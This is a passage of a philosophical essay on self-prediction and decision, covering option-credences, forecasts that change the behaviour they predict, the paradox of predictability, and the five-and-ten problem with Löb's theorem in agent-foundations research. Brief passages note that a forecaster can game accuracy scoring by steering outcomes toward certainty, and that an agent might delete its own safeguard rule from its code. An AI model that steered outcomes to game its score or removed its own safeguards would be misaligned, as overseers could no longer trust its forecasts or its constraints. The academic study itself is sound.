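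So if Mara may not have a credence that she will accept, she may not have one about whether her sister will be upset, at least while she has the other two. Defenders of the strong thesis accept this. But Hájek thinks the consequences become stranger when you do not know that the agent you are thinking about is you. You might read a detailed description of an agent's situation, form a credence about what she will choose, and then find out that you are that agent. He says it would be odd if your credence vanished at that point.

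Levi welcomes some of the theoretical consequences. Richard Jeffrey's decision theory gives probabilities to all propositions, including those about the agent's own acts, so Levi thinks it cannot be the right account of decision. He would also reject Newcomb's problem, in which someone has already predicted your choice. He keeps the probabilities of results given each act, and Rabinowicz agrees that those are enough for a theory of choice.

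### Joyce's deliberating agent

James Joyce, another decision theorist, thinks that agents need beliefs about their own decisions. Liu and Price (2019) quote his case at length in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*. Joyce agrees with Spohn that an option's probability is never a reason for or against it, and that "I am likely to do this, so I should" is always a fallacy. But he thinks these probabilities help explain how a decision comes about.

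In his model, Mara's confidence that she will decide to decline rises when she thinks of a reason to decline and falls when she thinks of a reason to accept. If the two options look equally good to her, she is equally confident of both decisions. She has decided when she becomes certain of one of them. To see the matter as under her control, she must also believe that she will do whichever she decides to do. This belief, together with her confidence in each decision, gives her a probability for each act.

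Mara's confidence about what she will do changes without any new evidence about her, but Joyce denies that she is therefore believing whatever she likes. He argues that beliefs of this kind make themselves true, so becoming more confident also gives her more evidence. From this he derives the *evidential autonomy thesis*: while a free agent deliberates, she may legitimately ignore any evidence she has about what she is likely to do. The thesis applies only to the acts she is deliberating about now.

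Liu and Price are not persuaded that control requires all this. Mara can believe that she would decline if she decided to, without giving that decision any probability, because one can treat conditional probabilities as basic. The philosopher Frank Ramsey, who in the 1920s defined credences by choices among gambles, thought one could have a degree of belief in A given B without a definite degree of belief in B.

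### How much of the dispute is about words

Liu and Price think Joyce and Levi disagree mostly about terminology. Ramsey's system calculates an agent's credences from her choices, so it can't assign her a credence about a choice she is now making. Ramsey's agent forms an intention and then believes that she will act on it. For Joyce's agent, forming the intention includes having a special kind of belief. Both accounts treat the question of what she will do differently from ordinary questions of fact, because she can make the answer true.

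We can also easily construct an agent for whom the strong thesis is false. Suppose Mara carries a phone that constantly estimates what she will do, and count Mara and the phone as one agent. That agent has option-credences, but few defenders of the thesis would mind, because they were not talking about such agents.

Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, take the same approach to Hájek's complaint that credences should not vanish when deliberation begins and reappear when it ends. Their title plays on his name for the thesis, "Deliberation Annihilates Reflexive Credences" (DARC). They imagine Miss Marple, who was 75 per cent confident before lunch that the butler did it, but found new evidence at lunch and is still thinking it over. A constable who reported that she *is* 75 per cent confident would be misleading his superior. She may still remember the old figure, but it has no authority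 until she finishes. If deliberation about what to do is also a kind of updating, it should produce similar gaps, and one can call the old figure a credence or not.

They still keep one substantive claim, which they base on transparency. A landlady asks whether you will have toast this morning, and then whether you expect to order toast this morning. The second question is supposed to be about you, but while you are still deciding, you can only treat it as a repeat of the first. By deciding whether to have toast, you may well come to know that you will. Until then, they argue, you cannot answer from evidence about yourself, because you are responsible for the answer. You can still predict whether you will order toast tomorrow.

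This seems too strong. In Hieronymi's adoption case, you believe on your friend's word that you will adopt, and you are still deciding whether to. Liu and Price could reply that the forecast is your friend's and not yours, just as a phone's forecasts belong to the phone and not to its owner. But you believe your friend's forecast yourself, and you have told her so. The case is also plausible, since people often say "I'll probably end up going" about a party when they haven't decided whether to go.

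Joyce's evidential autonomy thesis is safer, because it allows Mara to have evidence about her choice and requires only that she be free to set it aside. Liu and Price regard it as more fundamental than the crowding-out thesis. Vavova also opens her reply to Hájek with a claim about using evidence, that it is not rational to *take into account* evidence about what you are likely to do while you deliberate. Hájek, however, understands the view as forbidding the credence itself. Even Vavova's version needs some qualification, since Mara may sensibly plan around her weaknesses. But it allows Mara a credence of 70 per cent, provided she does not count it as a reason to decline.

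### What an option-credence reveals about a want

If Mara does have a credence of 0.7 that she will decline, its value as evidence of what she wants depends on how she formed it. If she worked it out from her past behaviour or took it from the program, it is no better as evidence than the record it came from, which her friend could use just as well. It may instead come from what Hájek calls a "tickle", a slight inclination that only she can notice. The credence is then a by-product of a preference that is taking shape. It is good evidence of that preference, but it adds little to the inclination itself, which Mara could already use as evidence.

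Others, however, might learn something from the probabilities an agent gives to her own choices, which could be used to represent indeterminate preferences. A ranking allows Mara to prefer staying, to prefer going, or to be indifferent, but perhaps none of these is true of her on Wednesday. A credence of 0.7 that she will stay would record that she leans towards staying without having settled on it. Hájek interprets option-credences this way when he says that a probability of 2/3 for ordering red wine might reflect a partial inclination towards red.

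The difficulty is that very different states of mind can produce the same credence. Someone who likes red and white wine equally and tosses a coin to choose has a credence of one half that she will drink red. The man fleeing Death also has a credence of one half about what he will do, though he definitely wants to live. Mara might have the same credence if she had no settled view about Lisbon, and she would be the only one of the three with an indeterminate preference.

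A slight change to the options could distinguish Mara's state from the wine drinker's. If she had been exactly indifferent, an extra 500 euros a year from the Lisbon company should make her prefer to accept, and her credence that she will accept should jump. If her preference was indeterminate, she would probably stay as torn as before, and her credence would barely change.

A high credence can also be mistaken for a strong preference. Under compliance, Mara may be 95 per cent sure that she will decline because going against the program seems pointless. Her prediction is accurate, but it does not reflect a strong preference for staying. She could check this by asking whether she would still expect to decline if the choir disbanded and her sister moved away. If so, the 95 per cent does not come from anything she values about staying.

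Under steering, however, her credence would also fall when she imagined losing the choir, as it would under tracking, because by then she does want to stay for things like the choir. To tell steering from tracking, she would need to know what her credence in declining was before she read the forecast, and whether it came from an inclination she already felt.

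## Forecasts that are told to the agent they describe

Suppose Mara's program had put the chance of her declining the job at 80 per cent. That figure might have been right as long as she didn't know it, but wrong once she read it, because she could then respond to it. To find a figure that stays right after she reads it, you would need to know how she would respond to each figure the program might show her.

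### The response function

Let $p$ be the announced probability that an agent does some act A, and let $r(p)$ be the probability that she does A after hearing $p$. For Mara, A is declining. The announced forecast is accurate only if

$$r(p) = p$$

A value of $p$ that satisfies this equation is a *fixed point*, a forecast that remains accurate after the agent has heard it and responded. A single decision cannot confirm a probability, so we can think of $r(p)$ as the share of a thousand people just like Mara who would decline after hearing the forecast $p$.

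| Agent | $r(p)$ | Accurate forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Unaffected | 0.7, whatever she hears | 0.7 |
| Mildly conforming | $0.2 + 0.6p$ | 0.5 |
| Fully conforming | 1 if $p$ is above one half, otherwise 0 | 0 and 1 |
| Fully contrarian | 0 if $p$ is above one half, otherwise 1 | None |

With the unaffected agent, a program that announces 0.7 is right, and it would have been just as right in private.

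For the mildly conforming agent, solving $p = 0.2 + 0.6p$ gives $p = 0.5$. Suppose that she would decline with probability 0.8 if she heard no forecast. A program that studies such people in secret will arrive at 0.8, but if it announces that figure, only 68 per cent of them decline. If it then announces 0.68, about 61 per cent decline. Each announcement is 60 per cent as far from 0.5 as the last, so the announcements converge to 0.5. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner present a general theorem of this kind. If a company keeps retraining a model on the behaviour that its last version produced, the model converges, provided that people do not respond too strongly to its predictions and the measure of error is well behaved.

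Once the program announces 0.5, its forecasts are accurate, yet 80 per cent of these people would have declined if it had said nothing. If people who hear no forecast do what they want, at least three in ten have taken a job that they would otherwise have wanted to turn down. An announced forecast can therefore be accurate and still differ from what the agent would have wanted without it, so accuracy alone does not show tracking. With the fully conforming agent, the forecaster needs to know nothing about her wants, because "she will certainly decline" and "she will certainly accept" would each come true if announced.

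The response function describes only behaviour, so steering and compliance can produce the same $r$.

Rewarding the forecaster for accuracy can make matters worse. Suppose the program pays a penalty equal to the squared difference between $p$ and the outcome, counting declining as 1 and accepting as 0. If forecasts had no effect, it would do best by announcing the true probability. With the mildly conforming agent, its expected penalty is

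$$r(p)(1-p)^2 + (1-r(p))\,p^2 = 0.2 + 0.2\,p(1-p)$$

The penalty is highest, at 0.25, when $p$ is 0.5, so the only accurate forecast receives the largest penalty. The penalty is lowest, at 0.2, when the program announces 0 or 1. If the program announces 1, 80 per cent of people decline, as they would have done without a forecast, but only 20 per cent decline if it announces 0. The scoring doesn't favour either announcement over the other.

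*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) explains that every scoring rule that makes honesty the only best policy for a forecaster without influence over the outcome also gives higher scores, on average, when the outcome is closer to certain. A reader's comment on the Alignment Forum post *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* concludes that a forecaster with influence can raise its score both by being accurate and by making the outcome more predictable.

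### When an accurate announcement exists

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate public forecasts of the economy were impossible because people would react to them. In 1954 Grunberg and Modigliani replied in *The Predictability of Social Events*, which considered prices, and Herbert Simon replied in a paper on polls that draw voters towards the leading candidate or the underdog. Both replies showed that at least one public forecast will come true if small changes in the forecast never cause sudden jumps in the outcome and the outcome stays within fixed limits.

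To prove this for a single probability, let $g(p) = r(p) - p$. Since $r$ lies between 0 and 1, $g(0)$ is at least 0 and $g(1)$ is at most 0. If $r$ is continuous, so is $g$, and $g$ must therefore equal zero for some $p$ between 0 and 1. At that $p$, $r(p) = p$, so the forecast is accurate. For several quantities at once, the proof uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which generalises this result.

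A continuous response guarantees a fixed point, but continuity isn't necessary, since the fully conforming agent has a fixed point without it. The fully contrarian agent has none because her response jumps from 1 to 0 as $p$ passes 0.5. If her chance of declining instead fell steadily from 1 to 0 as $p$ rose from 0.49 to 0.51, a forecast of 0.5 would be accurate.

Finding that forecast could still be difficult. Suppose a gentler contrarian has $r(p) = 1 - p$, so that 0.5 is again the only accurate forecast. If the program announces 0.8, only 20 per cent decline. If it then corrects the forecast to 0.2, 80 per cent decline, and it can keep alternating between the two indefinitely. To avoid this, it has to know the response function in advance. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, makes this point about Grunberg and Modigliani's forecasters, who must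 even know how far people will believe them.

Critics have doubted that we can learn much about people from the theorem. *Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem* (1982) argues that Simon misapplied Brouwer's theorem, and that what he needed to show was not really mathematical. According to *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023), the 1954 proofs have survived attacks on their logic, but some authors think real reactions are rarely continuous. In economics, Jordan found in *On the predictability of economic events* (1980) that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless it is based on a very narrow class of data.

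The doubt about continuity is more serious for one person than for a crowd. In a large group, the share of people who act a certain way can shift gradually from 60 to 61 per cent. But if Mara's circumstances and the announced number together determine what she does, $r(p)$ is always either 0 or 1, so it is continuous only if it is constant. The theorem then guarantees an accurate forecast only when the forecast doesn't affect what she does.

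A crowd can also make a forecast correct by believing it. Palacio-Vera's model contains "trackers", who do what they expect others to do, and "hermits", who do the opposite. (His "trackers" are unrelated to tracking in Mara's case.) When everyone is a tracker, as in a bank run, a public forecast that everyone believes can be correct even if no correct private forecast was possible.

### Two ways round a contrarian

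A forecaster can handle abrupt responses by choosing announcements at random. Suppose the program tosses a coin to decide whether to tell each of many fully contrarian people that their chance of declining is 0.49 or 0.51. Everyone who hears 0.49 declines, and everyone who hears 0.51 accepts. About half decline and the average forecast is 0.5, so the forecasts pass a test too coarse to separate 0.49 from 0.51. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* proves that randomised forecasts can pass whole families of such tests, however abruptly people respond. Each individual forecast in this example is still off by about a half.

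Another approach is to make the forecast conditional. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a simplified Covid-19 example in which a forecast of many cases leads the government to impose social distancing, so few cases follow, while a forecast of few cases leads it to do nothing, so many follow. Both forecasts turn out wrong, but "many cases without distancing, few with it" is correct whatever the government does. The method works if the forecast affects the outcome only through the condition, here distancing, and the condition and the outcome share no hidden causes.

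The program could likewise tell Mara, "If you still want to stay on Friday, you will decline." This statement can remain true however hearing it changes what she wants, because the condition accounts for any such change. It does not account for the forecast's effect if she merely complies. A conditional forecast would also leave her to find out for herself whether she wants to stay.

### The paradox of predictability

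In 1965 the philosopher Michael Scriven described a chooser who wants to do the opposite of whatever a predictor expects. The predictor does not announce the prediction, but the chooser has the same information and abilities as the predictor, so he can work it out himself and then defy it. Scriven concluded that human behaviour has an essential unpredictability.

A machine can do the same. *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (Ismael, 2019) describes a box with a red light and a green light. If you enter the prediction "green", it flashes red, and if you enter "red", it flashes green. Since the box is given the prediction, it does not have to compute the answer as quickly as the predictor does, as Scriven's chooser might. It also needs no human qualities, and an engineer could build one.

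The box becomes puzzling if the world is deterministic, meaning that the laws of nature and the complete state of the world at one time fix everything that happens later. Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew all of this and could calculate the whole future. If someone asks it which light will flash and enters its answer into the box, it seems that the answer must be right and also that the box must make it wrong.

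The response function makes this less puzzling. Determinism fixes which light follows each input, but it does not guarantee that any input will match the light that follows. The box is a fully contrarian agent, so its response function has no fixed point. If such a box exists, the intelligence gives a wrong answer or none at all, or the box breaks. Philosophers disagree about whether this needs a deeper explanation and, if so, which assumption about the intelligence to give up.

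Stefan Rummens and Stefaan Cuypers (2010) deny that a predictor inside the world can always predict what one outside it could. *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, by Dorst, explains their reasoning. An outside intelligence could calculate that the inside predictor will say "red" and that the box will then flash green. Its own prediction is not an event in that world, so nobody can enter it into the box, whereas the inside predictor's answer helps determine which light flashes. Dorst thinks this identifies what the paradox depends on but doesn't explain why such a predictor and the box cannot exist together. He also cites Garrett and Joaquin, who argue that a logical impossibility needs no further explanation.

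Ismael denies that an inside predictor could know enough to be sure of a prediction. However many past events you list, the laws allow a future in which something not on the list interferes, so you would also have to know that the list was complete. In relativity theory, what happens here tomorrow can depend on events so distant that light from them has not yet reached us, so nobody can collect all the relevant information today.

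But this seems more than the box requires. Someone who knew its wiring and saw what you entered could predict the light without knowing anything about distant stars. (Dorst makes a similar objection to explanations that rely on imprecise measurement, since one can build a device that small errors do not affect.) Another point in Ismael's account applies more directly. The predictor cannot calculate which light will flash without taking its own prediction into account, so it has to predict what it will predict. She compares this to asking a machine whether the answer it is about to display is "no". The machine cannot answer correctly, and more information would not help.

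Ismael had proposed in an earlier book that the predictor could not know the laws of nature, and Dorst prefers this solution. According to Humeanism, laws are patterns in the whole history of the world, including its future, so they depend partly on what the box will do.

Victor Gijsbers (2021) relates the paradox to the halting problem in computer science, according to Dorst. Alan Turing proved that no machine can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. If there were such a machine, one could write a program that uses it to predict whether that very program will stop, and then does the opposite. The machine would be wrong about this program, even though the program's instructions fix what it does. If the comparison is good, we should deny that a process governed by fixed rules must be predictable by some general method.

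Ismael criticises a related argument by Seth Lloyd, who uses the halting problem to explain why people feel free. She replies that someone who simulated her own decision could simply use the result to do the opposite, and that solving the halting problem would not change this. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) supports her on the role of computing power. It proves that for every device that makes inferences, there is something it cannot infer, even in a finite universe and even if the device can do more than any Turing machine. So the paradox does not come from a shortage of computing power. What it shares with Turing's proof is the construction, in which something consults a predictor about itself and does the opposite. (Programs that act on proofs about their own behaviour face a related difficulty.)

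*Constraints on physical reality* also allows that a second device could infer what the first cannot. Similarly, if Mara defies every forecast she hears, her friend can still predict her by finding out which forecast she heard and not telling her their own prediction.

### Whether defiance shows that a want is one's own

Ismael says that Rummens and Cuypers use the paradox to argue that people have "take-it-or-leave-it control" over the predictions they hear, even in a deterministic world. Ismael thinks people are free in the sense that they can defy such predictions and can decide without being bound by evidence about what they will decide. Even if she is right about freedom, the ability to defy a forecast does not show that one's preferences are one's own, because the box defies every forecast and has no preferences.

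A contrarian's act depends on the forecast as much as a conformist's does. The difference $r(1) - r(0)$ measures this dependence by comparing what an agent does when told that she certainly will do A with what she does when told that she certainly won't. It is 1 for a fully conforming agent, −1 for a fully contrarian agent, and 0 for an unaffected one. Anyone who knows that Mara is fully contrarian can get her to go to Lisbon by telling her that she will stay. Parents do the same when they try to get a small child to finish his peas by telling him that he never will.

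Defiance can come from something the person really wants. Oldenquist's Jones defied his own prediction to prove that he could do better, and he may fully endorse that wish. Mara might go to Lisbon because she hates the thought that a company can predict what she will do. But that is a preference about being predictable, and she could have it whether she would rather live in Lisbon or at home. A year later, she may still be living in Lisbon but no longer care about the program.

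More often, people defy forecasts selectively. Ismael describes a more sophisticated machine whose response to a prediction would depend on its other desires at the time. Suppose Mara wants to stay, so she would decline whether the program predicted "accept" or "decline". Her response function is constant. When the program predicts "decline" and she declines, an onlooker who expects independent people to defy predictions may think she has given in, although she is acting on her own preference.

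Even this ability to say no does not rule out steering. Suppose Mara had no settled view until Monday, when she read the forecast "decline" and came to want to stay. On Thursday, a friend tests her with a new forecast, "accept", and she rejects it without hesitation because she now wants to stay. The test shows that her preference is firm on Thursday. It does not show what she would have wanted if Monday's forecast had been different, which is what she needs to know. Researchers can estimate that for a group by giving different people different first forecasts, but Mara can read a first forecast only once.

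## An agent that acts on a proof about itself

Mara can read the program's forecast and do something else. A computer program with access to its own source code may be able to prove what it will do. Researchers in agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised reasoning agents, found that such a proof can lead an agent to take the option it likes less, even though what it wants hasn't changed.

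### The five-and-ten problem

In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) describe an agent that can take either 5 or 10 dollars and cares only about how much money it gets. It knows its own code and the code of its universe, which pays out whichever amount the agent takes. The agent spends a long time searching for proofs of statements of the form "if I take 5, I get $x$, and if I take 10, I get $y$". If it finds one in which $x$ is larger than $y$, it takes 5. Otherwise it takes 10. If it searches for long enough, it always takes 5, even though taking 10 would get it more money.

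To see why, let S be the statement "if the agent takes 5, it gets 5, and if it takes 10, it gets 0". Suppose S has a proof.

1. The agent's search eventually finds the proof.
2. According to S, 5 pays more than 10, so the agent takes 5.
3. The universe pays 5, so the first half of S is true.
4. The agent does not take 10. In standard logic an "if" statement is true whenever its "if" part is false, so the second half of S is true as well.

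So if S is provable, S is true. That alone does not show that S is provable. But the agent knows both pieces of code, so it can go through these steps itself and prove the sentence "if S is provable, then S is true". According to a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, any system of arithmetic that can prove this sentence can also prove S. In symbols, with $\Box S$ for "S is provable",

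$$\Box(\Box S \to S) \to \Box S$$

S is therefore provable after all. The agent finds the proof and takes the 5 dollars.

Löb's theorem is surprising, as an article in Inference explains. If the axioms are sound, everything provable is true, so "if X is provable, then X is true" holds for every sentence X. Yet the system can prove this implication only when it can also prove X. It cannot prove it for "0 = 1", because it would then also prove that 0 = 1. It can prove the implication for S because a proof of S would cause the act that makes S true.

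The agent has not made a logical mistake. "If I take 10, I get 0" is true only because the agent does not take 10, so the agent can't use it to predict what taking 10 would bring. Demski and Garrabrant call the proof of this statement a "spurious proof". Searching for longer does not help, because it only makes the agent more certain to find the proof.

*An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012) credits Benja Fallenstein with first noticing the problem. (UDT is updateless decision theory, which these agents were meant to formalise.) The outcome depends on how the agent searches for proofs. An agent that looks for short proofs first will take 10 in the simple case, because it can quickly show that taking 5 pays 5 and taking 10 pays 10. If the universe has to finish a long calculation before it pays the 10 dollars, the ordinary proof becomes longer, while the spurious one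 stays about the same length because it doesn't need to include that calculation. If the calculation ended in a payment of nothing, taking 5 would be correct, and the agent might do so by luck because of a spurious proof.

The argument also requires the agent to know roughly in what order it would find proofs. Benson-Tilsen (2014) points out in *UDT with Known Search Order* that the agent needs this knowledge to get from "a proof exists" to "I will find it". The agent does not need unlimited computing power. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proves a version of Löb's theorem for reasoners with limited memory and speed.

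### Whether the agent still prefers 10 dollars

The forum post *Issue with the 5/10 problem* objects that an agent that takes 5 dollars over 10 is not trying to maximise its money, whatever it believes about itself, and could learn this by watching its own behaviour. This objection relies on the economists' rule that derives preference from choice, which fails here for a reason similar to the one in Mara's case. The proof has changed only what the agent expects from the other option. The agent would still take whichever amount it had proved to be larger, so it prefers more money to less throughout.

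The agent acts out a prediction about itself to get what it wants, and it wanted the same thing before, so none of the three histories of Mara's decision quite covers this case. Demski and Garrabrant give another example, in which an agent almost always takes the left path. It reasons that it would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, and that it would then be insane, which would have many other bad consequences. If it always goes left *because* of this reasoning, something has gone wrong, since the right path may be perfectly good.

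People can reason a little like this. Mara might think that she would move to Lisbon only if she were having some kind of breakdown, and that a breakdown in a foreign city would be dreadful. She would then be comparing her life at home with a breakdown instead of with the job. Demski and Garrabrant think it is hard for a person to get completely stuck this way. Someone who knows she will take 10 dollars may feel that she would have to be blind to take 5, but this absurd idea does no harm, because 10 is the better choice.

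### Repairs and their costs

One repair has the agent check, before it compares options, whether it can prove that it will not take some option. If it can, it takes that option at once. Vladimir Nesov proposed the rule, and Vladimir Slepnev's post *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011) shows how it works. Suppose the agent could prove "if I take 10, I get 0". It can also prove "if I take 10, I get 10" from the universe's code. Together these prove that it does not take 10, so the rule makes it take 10, and its proof system has then proved something false. A sound system never does that, so the spurious proof cannot exist.

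Researchers call this rule "playing chicken with the universe". Like a contrarian who defies every forecast, the agent threatens to take any option it proves it will not take, but it never has to carry out the threat. The drawback is that the agent deliberately blocks its own self-knowledge. Benson-Tilsen adds that the agent might delete the rule from its code if it had the chance, and that the rule does not extend easily to agents that use probabilities. But he also proves that, for a simple class of agents that know their search order, only one search strategy guarantees the best result. The agent must first look, for each option, for a proof that taking it leads to the best conceivable outcome. This strategy amounts to the same threat. If the agent could prove that it would not take some option, it could also prove that taking it leads to the best outcome, because an "if-then" statement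 counts as true when its "if" part is false. It would then have a reason to take that option.

The threat protects the agent only when it reasons about itself. In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein apply the same search to a different program that always picks the worst of three options. Because the searcher can prove that this program never picks the middle option, it can also prove that picking the middle option would bring the top reward. If it checks the middle option before the best one, it recommends the middle one.

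Another fix is for the agent to act at random now and then. If it occasionally takes each option, it can learn from experience what follows. Being a little unsure of its own act is not enough, because it may still expect something absurd to happen if it acts differently, as the agent on the left path does. The agent must also be unable to predict when it will act at random, or it could treat those occasions as a special case and learn nothing about its ordinary choices.

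Exploration is dangerous when an act is irreversible. In the comments on the forum version of Demski and Garrabrant's *Decision Theory* (2018), Garrabrant gives the example of an agent that shuts itself off. Exploration can also mislead an agent, because the results of doing something at random may differ from the results of being someone who does it. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an applicant for a job as a security guard, whose interviewer is an excellent judge of character. A theft that even the applicant could not have predicted might go well, because the interviewer could not have foreseen it, but an applicant with a settled habit of stealing would not get the job.

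The agent could also evaluate its options without using any knowledge of its own choice. A comment on *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* describes a version whose proof search does not have the agent's code among its axioms. The search then cannot deduce that a proof of S would lead the agent to take 5, so the argument fails at the second step. This seems closest to what people do when they compare two banknotes and think only about the money. But it brings back a sharp boundary between the agent and the rest of the world, and the agent may need to reason across that boundary.

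Soares and Fallenstein illustrate this with two identical programs that must each cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 2, and if both defect, each gets 1. A lone defector gets 3 and leaves the other with nothing. An agent that treats its own choice as separate from its copy's does better by defecting whatever the copy does, so both defect and get 1. If each used the fact that they run the same code, both would cooperate and get 2. (Many decision theorists think that defecting is nevertheless rational.)

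*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) changes the logic so that Löb's theorem no longer follows. It shows that the standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once they contain sentences that refer to themselves. The logics of knowledge do so because they assume that whatever an agent knows is true, and by Löb's theorem such an agent could prove anything. Replacing these standard logics is a major change, because most models of agents in game theory, computer science and philosophy rest on one of them.

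### Gaifman's principle

The philosopher Haim Gaifman had already argued, in *Self-reference and the acyclicity of rational choice* (1999), that rational agents should not reason in such circles, which he compares to the liar paradox ("this sentence is false"). Under his *acyclicity principle*, your reasons for choosing an option may refer to any of the options, but not, in any essential way, to your choosing among them. He makes an exception for signalling, such as meeting a friend at the airport when she needs no help, just so that she knows you chose to come.

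One of his two paradoxes concerns a forecast. Clive asks Eve for a loan and promises to repay it with generous interest. Eve is inclined to agree. Cassandra, who is known for predicting people well, warns her that Clive will probably not keep his promise, and adds that Eve will lend him the money anyway. Eve values full repayment with interest at 13, repayment without interest at 7, refusing at 0, and losing the money at −16. She weights Cassandra's probabilities and her own, then combines them.

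| | Interest paid | No interest | Money lost | Value of lending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eve alone | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 8.9 |
| Cassandra's weight 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.28 | 0.42 | −0.86 |
| Cassandra's weight 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.36 |

Cassandra's record gives her a weight of 0.8, so Eve should refuse to lend the money. But Eve will regret either choice. If she refuses, Cassandra's second prediction is false and Cassandra's weight drops to 0.7, so Eve should have lent the money. If she lends it, the prediction comes true and Cassandra's weight rises above 0.8, so Eve should have refused.

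Gaifman answers that Eve cannot use Cassandra's advice to make her choice and also use that choice to judge how reliable Cassandra is. The second prediction can count towards Cassandra's record later, but for now Eve should ignore it and refuse the loan. This seems right, although Eve may still learn something useful from the prediction. If Cassandra expects Eve to lend because Eve is soft-hearted, Eve may suspect that her probability of 0.7 that Clive is honest is too high. She would then have a reason to doubt Clive that does not depend on what she chooses.

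Gaifman also considers someone who estimates the chance that he will accept a job offer or move to a new country. He suggests that such a person has in effect left the decision to a partner who acts by feel and whose habits he thinks he knows. That describes Mara well under compliance, but not on Wednesday, when she gives herself a 70 per cent chance of declining and is still thinking about the choir. Gaifman regards option-credences as harmless as long as they do not affect the deliberation.

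The five-and-ten agent breaks the principle because its reason for taking 5, that 10 pays nothing, depends on its taking 5. But the principle does not include a method for making an agent recognise such a reason. In the discussion of Slepnev's post, one reader proposed rejecting a conditional if the shortest way to prove it is to disprove its "if" part. Another replied that this test can be defeated by changing the formal system to make some proofs longer.

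### Whether predicting oneself well enough is deciding

The forum post *On decision-prediction fixed points* takes a more favourable view of self-prediction. It argues that an agent that models itself well enough also models its own thoughts, so in the limit its prediction is the same thing as a decision. Conversely, someone who has decided what to do and does not suffer from weakness of will has also predicted her next act. The post concludes that people who can predict themselves well enough should not suffer from weakness of will.

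This is plausible only for some ways of predicting. Gaifman describes a friend who knows his preferences and estimates, calculates faster than he does, and tells him which option he will choose. He can take that option, because she has finished a calculation he had already settled on. When a self-model works through the agent's reasons in this way, its prediction is close to a decision. A smoker who predicts from his past behaviour that he will be smoking by Friday may be just as accurate, but he hasn't decided to smoke and may wish he wouldn't. One reader of the post makes much the same objection.

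The discussion also contains an argument that such an agent would have nothing left to decide. If you know exactly what you will do, you cannot consider alternatives, because supposing that you act differently contradicts something you know, and anything follows from a contradiction. The reply is that someone who knows exactly which move a chess program will make can still ask what would happen if it made another.

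The reply works because the rules of chess determine what follows from a move, whatever led the program to make it. You can therefore be certain of your act and still compare it with the alternatives, as long as you don't use the fact that you won't choose them to infer what they would lead to. This fits Hieronymi's case of someone who is certain that she will marry and still decides to. The rejoinder in the discussion is that an agent that knew every logical consequence of its beliefs could not keep its certainty about its act out of that comparison. That may be a difficulty for an ideal reasoner, but no person knows every logical consequence of their beliefs.

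An agent's decision can match its prediction and still not serve what the agent wants. The five-and-ten agent proves that it will take 5, and it takes 5. According to the post, an agent may have several such self-confirming beliefs to choose from, and should choose the most productive one. But to do that, the agent would have to know what each option would bring, and a spurious proof gives it false information about this.

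## Intention as a belief that makes itself true

The five-and-ten agent takes 5 dollars because it has proved that it will. This looks like a fault in its design, but some philosophers think people do something similar whenever they act. In their view, an intention is a belief about what you will do, and holding that belief helps make it true. If they are right, Mara would act on a prediction about herself even if she had never heard of the program, and doing so would be a normal part of deciding.

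### Velleman's theory

The philosopher David Velleman set out this view in his book *Practical Reflection* (1989). When you tell a waiter "I'll have the salad", you both predict what you will eat and bring it about. Velleman thinks intentions work in much the same way. Holton (2009) explains in *Velleman on Intention* that an intention, in this theory, is an expectation that makes itself true. You hold it because you want it to come true, and you understand it as an expectation of this kind.

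The theory explains why intentions must be consistent with each other. Mara can want to spend Friday evening in Lisbon and also want to spend it at choir practice at home, but she cannot sensibly intend both. If intentions are beliefs, this follows from the ordinary rule against believing things that cannot both be true. The theory also explains why she can build other plans on an intention, since the intention includes a belief about where she will be.

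According to Velleman, expecting to do something leads people to do it because they want to understand what they are doing. In *Responses to Critics* (2014), he describes someone who finds herself sobbing uncontrollably. If she had no idea why, she would start to wonder, and her tears would taper off. But she knows what has hurt her, sees that crying makes sense, and settles down to have a good cry. He thinks crying becomes something she does only at that point. Grief is still her main motive. Her wish to understand herself can strengthen that motive or work against it, but cannot replace it.

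When she has to choose, this wish inclines her towards whichever option makes more sense to her. Once she expects to take one option, taking another would puzzle her, so the expectation gives her an extra motive to take the one she expects. In this theory, reasons against an act are facts that make it harder to understand. If she doesn't need new shoes, for example, she will find it odd to be buying a pair.

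Velleman later argued that the human will need not have evolved for its own sake. According to *Velleman's spandrel*, he regards it as a by-product of curiosity and self-awareness. A curious creature wants to understand what goes on around it. If it is also self-aware, it realises that it is part of what goes on, and it can make that part easier to understand by doing what it expects itself to do.

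### The actor who plays himself

In *How We Get Along*, Velleman (2009) compares an agent to an improvising actor. An actor improvising the part of a jealous husband has no script, so he has to keep working out what such a man would do next that the audience could follow. The chapter *Reflecting* turns this actor into an ordinary agent by supposing that he plays himself, with his own feelings and circumstances, and is his own audience. He can then satisfy his audience by doing what it is already prepared to understand, and the audience can rely on him to do so.

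This actor is not pretending, because he really has the feelings he acts on. But Velleman allows that he can also acquire a trait by playing it, as when a vague reaction becomes a definite attitude once he names it and acts accordingly. Mara could likewise read the forecast, think of herself as attached to home, and become attached as she acts on that thought. This would be steering, but it can still be authentic by Velleman's standard.

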